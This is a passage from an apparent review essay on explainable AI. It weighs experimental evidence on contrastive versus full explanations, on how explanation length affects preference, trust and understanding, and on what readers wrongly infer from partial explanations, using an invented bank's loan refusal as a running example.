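Trust did differ between the groups. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. (Elsewhere in the paper, Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but the contrastive group is ahead either way.)

He also found more confidence that the system had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, and a stronger feeling of understanding in the second. The result on understanding is weak because it comes from six separate tests. If contrast made no difference, at least one of six independent tests would still reach the usual significance threshold about a quarter of the time.

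Median trust in the group without explanations was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, higher than with full explanations and a little lower than with contrastive ones. None of these differences was significant. In the third and fourth scenarios, however, participants who had read full explanations were significantly less convinced that the system had acted correctly than those who had read no explanation. Contrastive explanations may therefore seem beneficial partly because they avoid the harm done by full ones.

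Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce trust when they are too long or complex. He also mentions an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations told people things they already knew. This could also apply to the pancake robot, which repeatedly told participants that its goal was to make pancakes.

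Higher trust is only desirable if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes both machines as trustworthy, so his results don't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a machine that makes mistakes.

### The problem of the wrong foil

Winikoff attributes the mixed preferences to contrastive answers that sometimes addressed a question participants had not asked. In the third scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. The first side had to be ready either way, so the program removed that reason and left only the one about the spatula. But someone who had never thought of throwing the pancake was probably wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment, and the program had removed the reason that answered this.

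Winikoff offers this account for the third scenario, but it also fits the fourth. The drone had agreed to guide a responder and then moved towards a charging station. The natural question is why it did this instead of guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. The program used a different foil, charging the battery straight away, so it answered that the drone was not yet at the station. It left out the low battery because that would also have been a reason to charge straight away.

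The text in the fourth scenario named the foil, with the words "instead of charging the battery". The text in the third did not, so participants couldn't know that the answer was about throwing. Naming the foil shows readers which question the program has answered, but it doesn't restore the missing reason, and participants in the fourth scenario still preferred the full explanation. They already knew about the low battery from the description of the situation, so they apparently wanted the explanation to include the relevant reason even when they knew it.

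The same thing could happen with the invented bank. Suppose the applicant has in mind the neighbour with the same income but less debt. If the bank assumes the applicant means the neighbour who earns more, it will answer "your income was too low". That is true, but the applicant knows the bank approved somebody with the same income, so the answer makes the decision look arbitrary.

Winikoff formed his account after seeing the results, and he did not ask participants what they had expected the machines to do. Several of the scenarios would also fit a simpler account, in which people may prefer any answer that contains the reason they consider most important, whether or not it is contrastive. In the second scenario, the contrastive answer kept the obvious reason, the lack of a mixer, and removed only goals that anyone could guess. In the first, the full explanation was so repetitive that participants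 might have preferred almost any shorter text. Researchers could test the two accounts by asking participants what they expected to happen, then giving half an answer about that alternative and half an answer about a different one.

Letting users name the foil, as Winikoff recommends, may not always work. Miller had already warned that getting a foil from a person "may be difficult or even infeasible". A user surprised by a decision may not know which alternatives the system could have chosen.

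### Causal and counterfactual answers in a smart home

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compares preferences for counterfactual and causal explanations across different situations in smart homes and offices, where automatic rules control the lights, blinds and speakers. Causal explanations state the conditions behind what happened. In one scene, the blinds had come down only halfway. The causal explanation was that someone had pressed the button twice and the plant lights were off. The counterfactual explanation was that the blinds would have come down completely if the plant lights had been on.

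The researchers recruited 17 participants for the study through personal contacts. In a 15-minute interview, each participant saw six confusing scenes on slides. After each scene, they ranked three slips of paper, which represented a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Neither type of explanation was a clear favourite. Participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but also ranked them last more often. They generally liked having no explanation least.

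Preferences depended on the situation. Participants under time pressure tended to prefer causal explanations, while those who strongly wanted an explanation or wished to change what had happened tended to prefer counterfactual ones. The preference for counterfactuals was stronger when a person could make the suggested change. Participants who had said at the start that they liked short, solution-oriented explanations also tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who liked longer explanations with reasons tended to choose causal ones.

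At the end of the study, participants rated the language of causal explanations higher than that of counterfactuals, with means of 4.24 and 2.94. Counterfactuals rated very slightly higher for content, at 3.65 against 3.53, a total difference of two rating points across 17 people. The counterfactuals came from a template with an "if" clause and a conditional verb, so better wording might close much of the gap in language ratings without changing their content.

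These findings are tentative. The 102 rankings came from only 17 people, who may have wanted to please researchers they knew. Trapp and colleagues report the patterns by context as counts and averages, without statistical tests. Causal explanations did especially well in the first two situations, which were urgent or straightforward, so the order of the situations may partly explain the apparent effect of urgency.

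The explanations also differed in content as well as form. In one scene, the causal explanation for a silent speaker was that the system had executed no rule, which barely explains the silence. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would have been on if there had been no meeting. People who preferred the counterfactual explanation may have done so just because it was more informative.

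The program may use the wrong foil here too. It receives the foil from another piece of software and treats it as what the user wanted. Trapp and colleagues did not test whether the two match. If Alice finds a lamp on but wanted it dimmed, an explanation of how it could have been off is correct but of little use to her.

### Predicting what the user would have chosen

A system could also estimate the foil from what people usually think. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for an invented person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities.

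The researchers trained one model on a kinesiology expert's choices and another on lay people's choices. For Natalie, the expert model selects pilates, while the lay model predicts that people will pick resistance training. Participants given the contrastive explanation therefore read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The alternative, a full explanation that the researchers call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people usually do it in groups.

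The researchers recruited 800 people in the United States and analysed responses from 628, after excluding those who answered too quickly, took too long or seemed not to understand the task. Each participant made 5 choices without help, 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more without help. The last 5 choices tested whether participants had learned anything they could use on their own.

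The study had five groups. One had no AI, one had full explanations, and three had contrastive explanations that differed in how the foil was chosen. In the first of these three, the foil was the predicted lay choice, and in the second it was a random choice from the list. In the third, participants first made their own choice, which served as the foil. If their choice matched the AI's, they received a full explanation instead.

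| Group | Correct on later unaided choices | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Full explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

These averages are adjusted for participants' scores before they received any help. The group with predicted foils did significantly better on the later unaided choices than the group with full explanations. The gap of eight percentage points is less than half an extra correct answer per person over five questions. That is small, but participants had received help with only 14 choices, and full explanations did not significantly improve scores compared with no AI.

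It is less certain that the quality of the foil caused the benefit. The groups with predicted and random foils saw explanations in the same format, so comparing them isolates the choice of foil. The six-point difference between them fell just short of statistical significance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative in this task, which would have made the two groups similar. They also used one model of the average person, although the lay choices it learned from varied a great deal, so many participants must have seen a predicted foil that they would not have chosen.

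Participants whose own choice was used as the foil did not learn significantly more than those who received full explanations, although this foil should be ideal because it doesn't have to be guessed. They also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than participants who received contrastive explanations with a predicted foil. It is probably unpleasant to be told after every choice why another one was better. This result may not apply to Winikoff's advice that users should name the foil themselves, because the experiment only tested people who had committed to an answer and then heard that it was inferior. A user who asks "why not resistance training?" out of curiosity might react differently.

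Contrastive explanations did not protect participants from bad advice. The researchers set the simulated AI to be right about 71 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people with AI help chose correctly in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for people without help. Those who saw predicted foils followed the wrong suggestions as often as those who saw full explanations.

The design may partly explain this. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse choice, so the explanation gave fairly convincing reasons to prefer the better of two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which contrastive explanations did reduce reliance on a language model's wrong answers. Those explanations gave evidence for and against each claim. This suggests that explanations reduce reliance on wrong answers more when they present evidence for both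 sides than when they mention the alternative mainly to reject it.

Participants in this experiment learned how to choose exercises. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict the AI's suggestions, which would have shown an understanding of the system, and did not follow them beyond the session. The result is therefore most relevant to people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as a loan officer who wants to improve. It is less relevant to a refused applicant, who usually needs to know how one system works and may deal with it only once.

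### When people prefer contrast, and when it helps

Most of these comparisons mix contrast with length, so people who like contrastive explanations may just like that they are short. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) treats the two as separate features and compares six styles of explanation, with a refused loan as one of the examples. Some styles contrast the decision with the opposite outcome, some compare it with a similar case, and some make no comparison. The styles also vary in how much information they give, from a few key factors to all the relevant ones. People did not generally prefer the contrastive explanations or find them the easiest to understand.

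Lay users therefore do not always prefer contrastive answers. They seem to prefer them when the answer keeps the reason they were looking for and leaves out what they could have guessed, as with the missing mixer. The smart-home study suggests, more tentatively, that they like to hear about an alternative when they want to make it happen and have time to think. They prefer the full explanation when the contrast is with an alternative they would never have considered.

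The best evidence that contrast helps comes from the exercise experiment, where participants learned more when the explanation addressed a mistake that people commonly make. But a random foil was as good as a predicted one for their sense of competence and freedom, and across the groups with AI help, feeling competent had no correlation with learning. In Winikoff's study, contrastive explanations raised trust even though participants did not consistently prefer them. He notes that Amitai and colleagues found the same mismatch between preference and effectiveness in an experiment on another kind of AI agent.

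Unlike these systems, a bank can safely assume that a refused applicant wanted to be approved, because its decision has only two outcomes. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to be most valuable where there are many options and the foil is less obvious. But the bank still doesn't know which approved customer, if any, the applicant is comparing themselves with. If it has to guess, it should at least name the comparison in the letter, so that an applicant who meant something else can see that the bank answered a different question.

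## Do users prefer short explanations?

Several arguments for short explanations have already come up. Miller found that people usually cite one or two causes when they explain things to each other, the CFPB doubts that a fifth reason helps an applicant, and contrastive answers are short because they leave out whatever the fact and the foil share. Another reason comes from the psychologist George Miller (a different Miller), who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) take this to suggest that explanations need some kind of size limit.

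Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, cite a model of attention in which people work through a demanding explanation only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort of reading it. They also mention a study of programmers learning Smalltalk, in which teaching that kept reading to a minimum helped people understand programs up to a hundred times faster than traditional instruction did. Companies seem to favor short explanations too. In 2013, for example, the music service Pandora explained its recommendations in a single sentence.

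### Three ways to be short

An explanation can be short because it cites few causes, uses few words, or covers little of the system. These often go together, but not always. The invented bank could write, "Your score is twice your income minus three times your debt, plus your years in the job, and you need 8." With income and debt in units of 10,000, that sentence covers the entire system and names all three inputs in about twenty words. A two-page letter about the dangers of borrowing would use far more words but cite only one cause and leave out most of the system.

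A customer who asks for a shorter letter could therefore mean any of three things. Experiments on short explanations have varied all three, sometimes at once, which explains much of why their results seem to disagree.

### The preference for a single cause

The usual evidence that people like simple explanations concerns the number of causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to play a doctor on an alien planet whose patient had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Asked why, 39 per cent of this group said that it was more likely, 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and only 17 per cent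 mentioned simplicity itself.

Those who thought one disease was more likely had a reasonable argument, because if all the diseases are equally rare, catching one is more probable than catching two. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, in eight versions with 18 students each. The table shows five of these versions. The middle column assumes that having one disease does not affect the chance of having another.

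| Aliens with the single disease (of 750) | Aliens expected to have both of the others | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% |

The students did respond to the numbers, but they started with a strong bias towards one cause. Lombrozo fitted a curve to all eight groups and found that it corresponded roughly to

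odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (probability of the one disease ÷ probability of both others)

The two diseases together had to be about four times as probable as the single disease before the students were evenly split. When the two were only twice as probable, the formula gives odds of 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of the single disease, which is the 67 per cent in the table.

The bias also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, students saw a series of pictures of healthy and sick aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the single-disease one, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while the other students estimated 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent.

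The preference largely disappeared once the students no longer had to combine the probabilities themselves. In the version with 73 aliens, Lombrozo added a sentence saying that about 73 had both diseases, and the share choosing the single disease fell from 61 to 17 per cent. Without that sentence, asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one lowered the share only to 46 per cent, which was not a significant change. People apparently use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they haven't worked out.

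This finding supports short refusal letters less than it might seem, because Lombrozo's students had to guess which of several rival explanations was true. The bank knows that all three of its reasons for refusing the loan are true, so it only has to decide how many to mention. Someone can be reluctant to assume a second disease without good reason but still want to know if a doctor has found a second disease.

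### When people favour more causes

Later research found that the preference for few causes depends on the case. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, attribute this to two opposing rules of thumb. A simple explanation seems more probable before anyone looks at the evidence, but a complex one often accounts for the evidence better, because more causes have more chances to produce each part of it. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, report that people leaned towards complex explanations where chance played a role, and favoured simple ones more for physical systems than for social ones.

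The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each read one simple and one complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the two causes were together enough to produce one effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. A refused loan is one effect with several contributing inputs, so it is more like the modest case than Treda's.

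People who read real explanations seem to prefer the fuller ones. Blom and colleagues describe research by Zemla and colleagues, who collected explanations from Wikipedia, a how-things-work website and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects. Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that readers want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Another possibility is that people who know a subject well may write both more and better about it. Lim and Oppenheimer avoided this problem by writing the texts themselves. They found that satisfaction rose as explanations became more complex, and rose faster when the event itself was complex.

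*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, the small study with Kate's loan, supports the same conclusion. Participants chose between "even if" statements with and without a reason. The invented bank might tell its applicant, "Even if you had owed only 7,000, we would have refused you." That is true, since the score would have been 8 − 2.1 + 2 = 7.9, but the applicant will probably wonder what the obstacle was. A longer version could add "because your income is 40,000".

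Fifteen people each compared two versions of an explanation, one with an added reason, in 32 loan scenarios. They chose the version with the added reason 69 per cent of the time when the bank had approved the loan and 80 per cent of the time when it had refused. The statistical tests compared these percentages with an even split, but with only 15 participants, a few who consistently chose the same kind of version could have changed the result considerably.

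The longer version was still only one sentence with one reason, so the preference for it is compatible with the advice to give one or two reasons and doesn't show that people would choose six over two. In a second study by the same researchers, which did not vary length, fifteen new participants compared two "even if" statements that both lacked a reason, one of which the researchers' method rated as good and the other as bad. They chose the good one 69 per cent of the time for accepted loans and 81 per cent for refused ones, almost exactly the figures from the first study. Improving the content of a short explanation therefore changed people's choices about as much as adding a reason did.

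### Which details people miss

Blom and colleagues studied which details people want. They used Consensus, a program that combines reports and sensor data by formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing. The program records every step behind each conclusion, and this record is far too detailed for most readers. The researchers turned it into a graph of facts, rules and conclusions, shortened the graph by removing up to three kinds of content, and put the result into ordinary English.

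The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. On each page, participants saw a prediction about the weather or a ship, with a shorter explanation and a longer one side by side. They rated both explanations using five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and said whether the longer one contained anything extra that helped them understand the prediction.

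Participants usually rated the longer version higher, but the results depended on what the shorter one had left out:

| Content removed | Example | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that merely combine or repeat facts | "We know X, therefore X" | Ratings did not differ significantly, and 65% found nothing helpful in the longer version |
| Background facts | 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 degrees | Many dismissed this one as common sense, but missed the humidity level in a prediction of thunderstorm asthma |
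| General rules that link facts to the conclusion | Why certain conditions lead to fog | Most comments described the rules as helpful |

Blom and colleagues conclude that satisfaction was related more to coherence, meaning how well the causes in an explanation fit together, than to simplicity. One participant called an explanation of fog "disjointed" because it listed the conditions without the rule that connected them. Five experts with a defence background made similar comments. They disliked repetition and trivial steps, but one pointed out that a conclusion about "illegal fishing activities" made no sense without the definition of the term, because that definition didn't require any fish.

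A bank's refusal letter that lists "income, debt, time in job" has the same weakness, because it omits the rules that connect these three causes to the refusal. Adding the rules would make the letter longer without adding a cause.

Blom and colleagues did not measure coherence separately, but inferred its importance from which omissions lowered the ratings and from what participants wrote. Two of the five statements were about whether the explanation was complete and sufficiently detailed, which favours a longer text almost by definition. Seeing both versions together may also have favoured the longer one, as in Winikoff's survey. But neither effect would explain why repetition, which also adds length, did not raise the ratings.

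### What extra lines cost the reader

The clearest evidence for brevity comes from experiments in which people had to use an explanation instead of just judging it. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed the 452 who could do the practice questions. Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied some aliens and was recommending food or medicine for them. The explanation was a list of rules, and participants had to say whether the recommendation followed from it. In one example, an alien is coughing at the weekend and the system recommends fruit and grains. One rule counts coughing as a sign of "windy", and another prescribes fruit or grains for a windy weekend. Using aliens made prior knowledge useless, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand to control every feature.

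They then made the rule lists more complex in different ways. The table shows how many more seconds participants who answered correctly took with each addition, and how it changed their rating of the explanation on a ten-point scale. Asterisks mark estimates that are not significant after correction for all 30 tests in the paper.

| Addition | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine | Rating, food | Rating, medicine |
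|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| One more term in a rule's conclusion | 1.3* | 1.7* | −0.19 | −0.03* |
| One more new concept, such as "windy" | 8.4 | 4.6 | −0.21 | −0.02* |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1* | −0.18 | −0.15 |

People took nearly half a minute longer with ten-line explanations than with two-line ones, the largest difference in length in the experiment, and gave ratings about one and a half points lower. Their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who struggled with the practice questions, so any difficulty was likely to show up as extra time.

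Defining a new term can shorten an explanation but make it harder to use. A bank, for example, might define "stable applicant" once at the top of its letter and use the term afterwards. But participants were unexpectedly 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the condition each time than when they defined a term for it, such as "windy". They also seemed to prefer the spelled-out version, though that difference was not significant after correction.

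*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to two further tasks. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, and the pattern was similar in every task. Lage and colleagues also cite a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people had more trouble predicting a model's output accurately when its explanation was longer.

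These experiments show that long explanations have drawbacks, but the tasks gave participants little use for the extra lines. Participants had to check one recommendation for one alien, and most lines in a ten-line list covered situations other than that alien's. Someone refused a personal loan would find it just as tedious to read the bank's rules for business loans. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about lines that readers need. Participants also never had to learn how the system worked in general, because every question involved a new alien with new rules.

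### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues studied what happens when people try to understand a whole system. They distinguish two qualities that a short explanation may lack. Soundness is how accurately each part of the explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

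In the bank example, "Your debt of 10,000 took three points off your score" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out income, time in the job and the pass mark. "We approve everyone who earns at least 45,000 and refuse everyone else" covers all applications but is unsound, because the applicant's neighbour, who earns 40,000 and owes only 5,000, was approved. So a writer can shorten an explanation either by leaving out parts of the system or by describing a simpler system than the real one.

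The study's prototype recommended songs in two stages. It first compared each participant's favourite artists with the habits of 200,000 listeners, found the 15 most similar people and collected artists they played. Then 100 decision trees voted on whether the participant would like particular songs by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had picked it.

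There were four groups of four or five people:

| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real decision trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners and the system's certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real decision trees | 5 similar listeners |
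| Complete but oversimplified | A tree with a single feature, such as loudness | As for the sound and complete group |

All groups also received a list of the song features that the system could use.

The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or understanding of how the system worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The sound and complete group had three of the four highest scores. Most of the medium group were near the bottom, and the sound but incomplete group also did badly. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to do best.

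Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with sound explanations gave much of their attention to the complicated trees and looked at the flow chart less often. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 for the others. But not everything that made the explanations more complete was useful. Only two participants mentioned the system's certainty, once each.

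Oversimplification reduced trust. The three lowest trust scores came from the group with single-feature trees. One participant in that group couldn't understand why the explanation "keeps going back to" loudness. Kulesza and colleagues also report that very unsound explanations demanded more mental effort, presumably because people tried to reconcile them with the songs they were hearing. Yet despite its low trust scores, this group was the most positive about whether the explanations' benefits outweighed their downsides.

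Participants also could not tell what was wrong with an explanation. Those given the oversimplified trees correctly judged their explanations inaccurate, but also thought the explanations left out important information, even though they were among the most complete in the study. If that is typical, a customer who complains that a letter is "too short" may have noticed that something in it is false.

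With so few people in each group, chance could have produced much of this pattern, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. The scoring also favored the groups that saw the flow chart, because the chart gave them more correct things to say. Testing how well participants could predict recommendations would have been fairer. A single-sentence explanation from a commercial recommender might be described as both unsound and incomplete. No group received an explanation of that kind, so the study did not test the shortest explanations.

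The participants were also unusually attentive, because a researcher questioned them after every song in sessions of up to two hours. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people who had no direct control over the system's reasoning showed very little interest in any kind of explanation. The same person might ignore the flow chart at home but study one carefully after being refused a loan.

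### How length persuades

Longer explanations can also make people more confident without good reason. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 301 participants, who saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants could not judge the multiple-choice questions on their own. Their own answers were right about as often as the model's, and when they chose a different answer from the model, they usually did worse.

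The second experiment tested the effect of length on 179 participants, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the result is about readers. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were most confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation, less confident with a short one, and least confident with none. The model generated its answer before the explanation, so the extra words could not have made the answer more accurate.

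Long explanations didn't help people spot mistakes either. Steyvers and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and calculated how often a participant had been more confident in the correct one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants managed 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a gap small enough to count as evidence that length made no difference. The models' internal confidence scores were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

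Honest wording was more useful to participants than length. They lowered their estimates considerably when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected only the cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal score, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

In everyday chatbot use, longer responses tended to get higher ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people had rated 29,347 responses by 21 language models. Up to four models answered the same request, and participants scored each response from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features they measured, the researchers found that length had the strongest link with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. When participants later compared two responses from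 the same model, the link was weaker, at 1.8 points.

People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. That perception was almost unrelated to the share of numbers and names in the text, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of informativeness. This doesn't prove that length misled anyone. A longer response with the same density of facts contains more facts in total, and the researchers did not check whether the facts were true. The data are also correlational, so the longer responses may have been better in ways that nobody measured. Steyvers and colleagues provide stronger evidence of misplaced confidence because they varied the length of explanations for the same answers.

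These results seem to contradict Winikoff's finding that people trusted his robot and drone less with full explanations than with contrastive ones. The readers' knowledge may explain the difference. The pancake robot's full explanations contained much that people already knew. People who can't answer a physics question are less able to recognise padding, and may take a long explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, but Narayanan and colleagues mention a similar risk in medicine. Bussone and colleagues found that overly detailed explanations from decision-support systems increased clinicians' trust and made them rely on the systems too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

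### What each study shortened

Once the three meanings of "short" are separated, most of the results fit together:

| Study | What the longer version had more of | Effect of the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Lombrozo | Causes | Fewer people chose it, unless they knew that it was more probable |
| *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* | Causes (one instead of none) and a few words | More people chose it |
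| Blom and colleagues | Causes, linking rules and words | Higher ratings, except for repetition and common knowledge |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Words, mostly on cases that did not apply | Slower answers and lower ratings |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Coverage of the system, and words | Better mental models |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Words | More confidence, with no better sense of which answers were right |
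| Chen and colleagues | Words | Higher ratings |

Of the experiments here, only Lombrozo's changed the number of causes and almost nothing else, and they concern explanations that might be false. The experiments on word count had different results because readers had different tasks. People who had to search the text for an answer disliked extra lines, while those who only had to form an impression of it were impressed by them. Coverage has the least evidence, with 17 participants, though it probably matters most to someone who wants to know how a system will treat their next application.

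None of these experiments let people ask for the length they wanted. The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest, because participants could write comments after each conversation and the original survey did not mention length. An automated search of the comments found that 24 per cent of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response and 7 per cent for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, since the search missed most indirect requests. The comments reflected real differences in taste, as people who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. But the median response was only 57 words long, so people who asked for more may not have wanted responses as long as 500 words.

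## What is lost in a short answer, and can detail on request restore it?

Suppose the invented bank writes to its refused applicant, "Your debt was too high." That is true, because a smaller debt would have led to approval. But many readers would wrongly conclude that their income was fine, when a higher income would also have led to approval.

People naturally draw this conclusion because, in ordinary conversation, someone who knows of a second important reason usually mentions it. But it can lead to bad decisions. An applicant who thinks that only debt counts might change jobs to get a signing bonus that pays off all of the debt. If the new job pays 35,000, the score is 7 − 0 + 0 = 7, the same as before, and the bank refuses again.

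### What people infer from correct but partial explanations

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested such inferences with 200 people in the United Kingdom, many more than in the credit card interviews described earlier. Of the 200, 79 per cent had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone was at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and a different patient. The researchers chose models simple enough to explain exactly, so participants' errors could not come from inaccurate explanations.

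After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement and left the other open, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance does not show whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
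|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the paper's regression. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance with three of the four explanations. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. Participants also commonly assumed that the measurements named in a counterfactual were the most important ones, an error much like the one about the loan.

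People who understood what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart and the whole model, people who judged a statement true or false when the explanation left it open were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people misread partial explanations in general. Participants found the whole model hard to understand, yet they misread it about as often as the two easy explanations. Only the counterfactuals led to significantly fewer misreadings. Participants also considered the counterfactuals the least sufficiently detailed, perhaps because their gaps were more noticeable.

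The test may exaggerate how often people make such inferences unprompted, since each statement suggested an inference to them. Some participants may also have answered from general knowledge. Someone who says that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes may be relying on their knowledge that it raises the real risk. That answer is still a mistake about the model, but the chart didn't cause it.

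### Pairing explanations so that each corrects the other

The bank could add a disclaimer, such as "This does not mean that your income was high enough." Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that any explanation leaves out far too much for a disclaimer to cover. A disclaimer also teaches readers little about the model and may reduce their trust in it. The bank could instead let people explore the system freely, but they may never find the information they need.

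Their alternative is to pair explanations. A designer first works out what an explanation conveys and what readers are likely to infer wrongly from it, then chooses a second explanation that corrects the error. The second should add something new, repeat little of the first, and share enough with it for readers to connect the two. It may be more general or more specific. In their example, a feature attribution shows a patient that cholesterol contributed most to a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may infer that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual then shows that lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual alone might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects.

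The letter refusing the loan could also give both explanations, the counterfactual about debt and the attribution from the first table. The applicant could then see that income mattered, and would be less likely to take a negative number as advice to increase the input, as some people did in the credit card interviews.

The proposal includes a formula for how much a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X:

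IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two explanations share. The pair with the highest possible score isn't the best, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to connect. Such quantities have exact definitions in information theory, where the notation comes from, but Xuan and colleagues only list things that could go into H, such as the number of inputs and the length of the text. Designers therefore can't yet use the formula to rank real pairs. Choosing a pair by judgement is also difficult. The earlier paper on misreadings suggested adding overall feature importance to counterfactuals, but the later one gives that combination as an example of a poor match.

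Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the pairs on users. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) cites related experiments with mixed results. Baniecki and colleagues found that a sequence of explanations helped specialists understand a model's wrong predictions better than a single explanation did. But Hase and Bansal found that combining several methods did not significantly improve people's ability to predict a model's behavior. Neither experiment used explanations chosen to correct a known misreading, which is the main point of the proposal.

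### Revealing detail in steps

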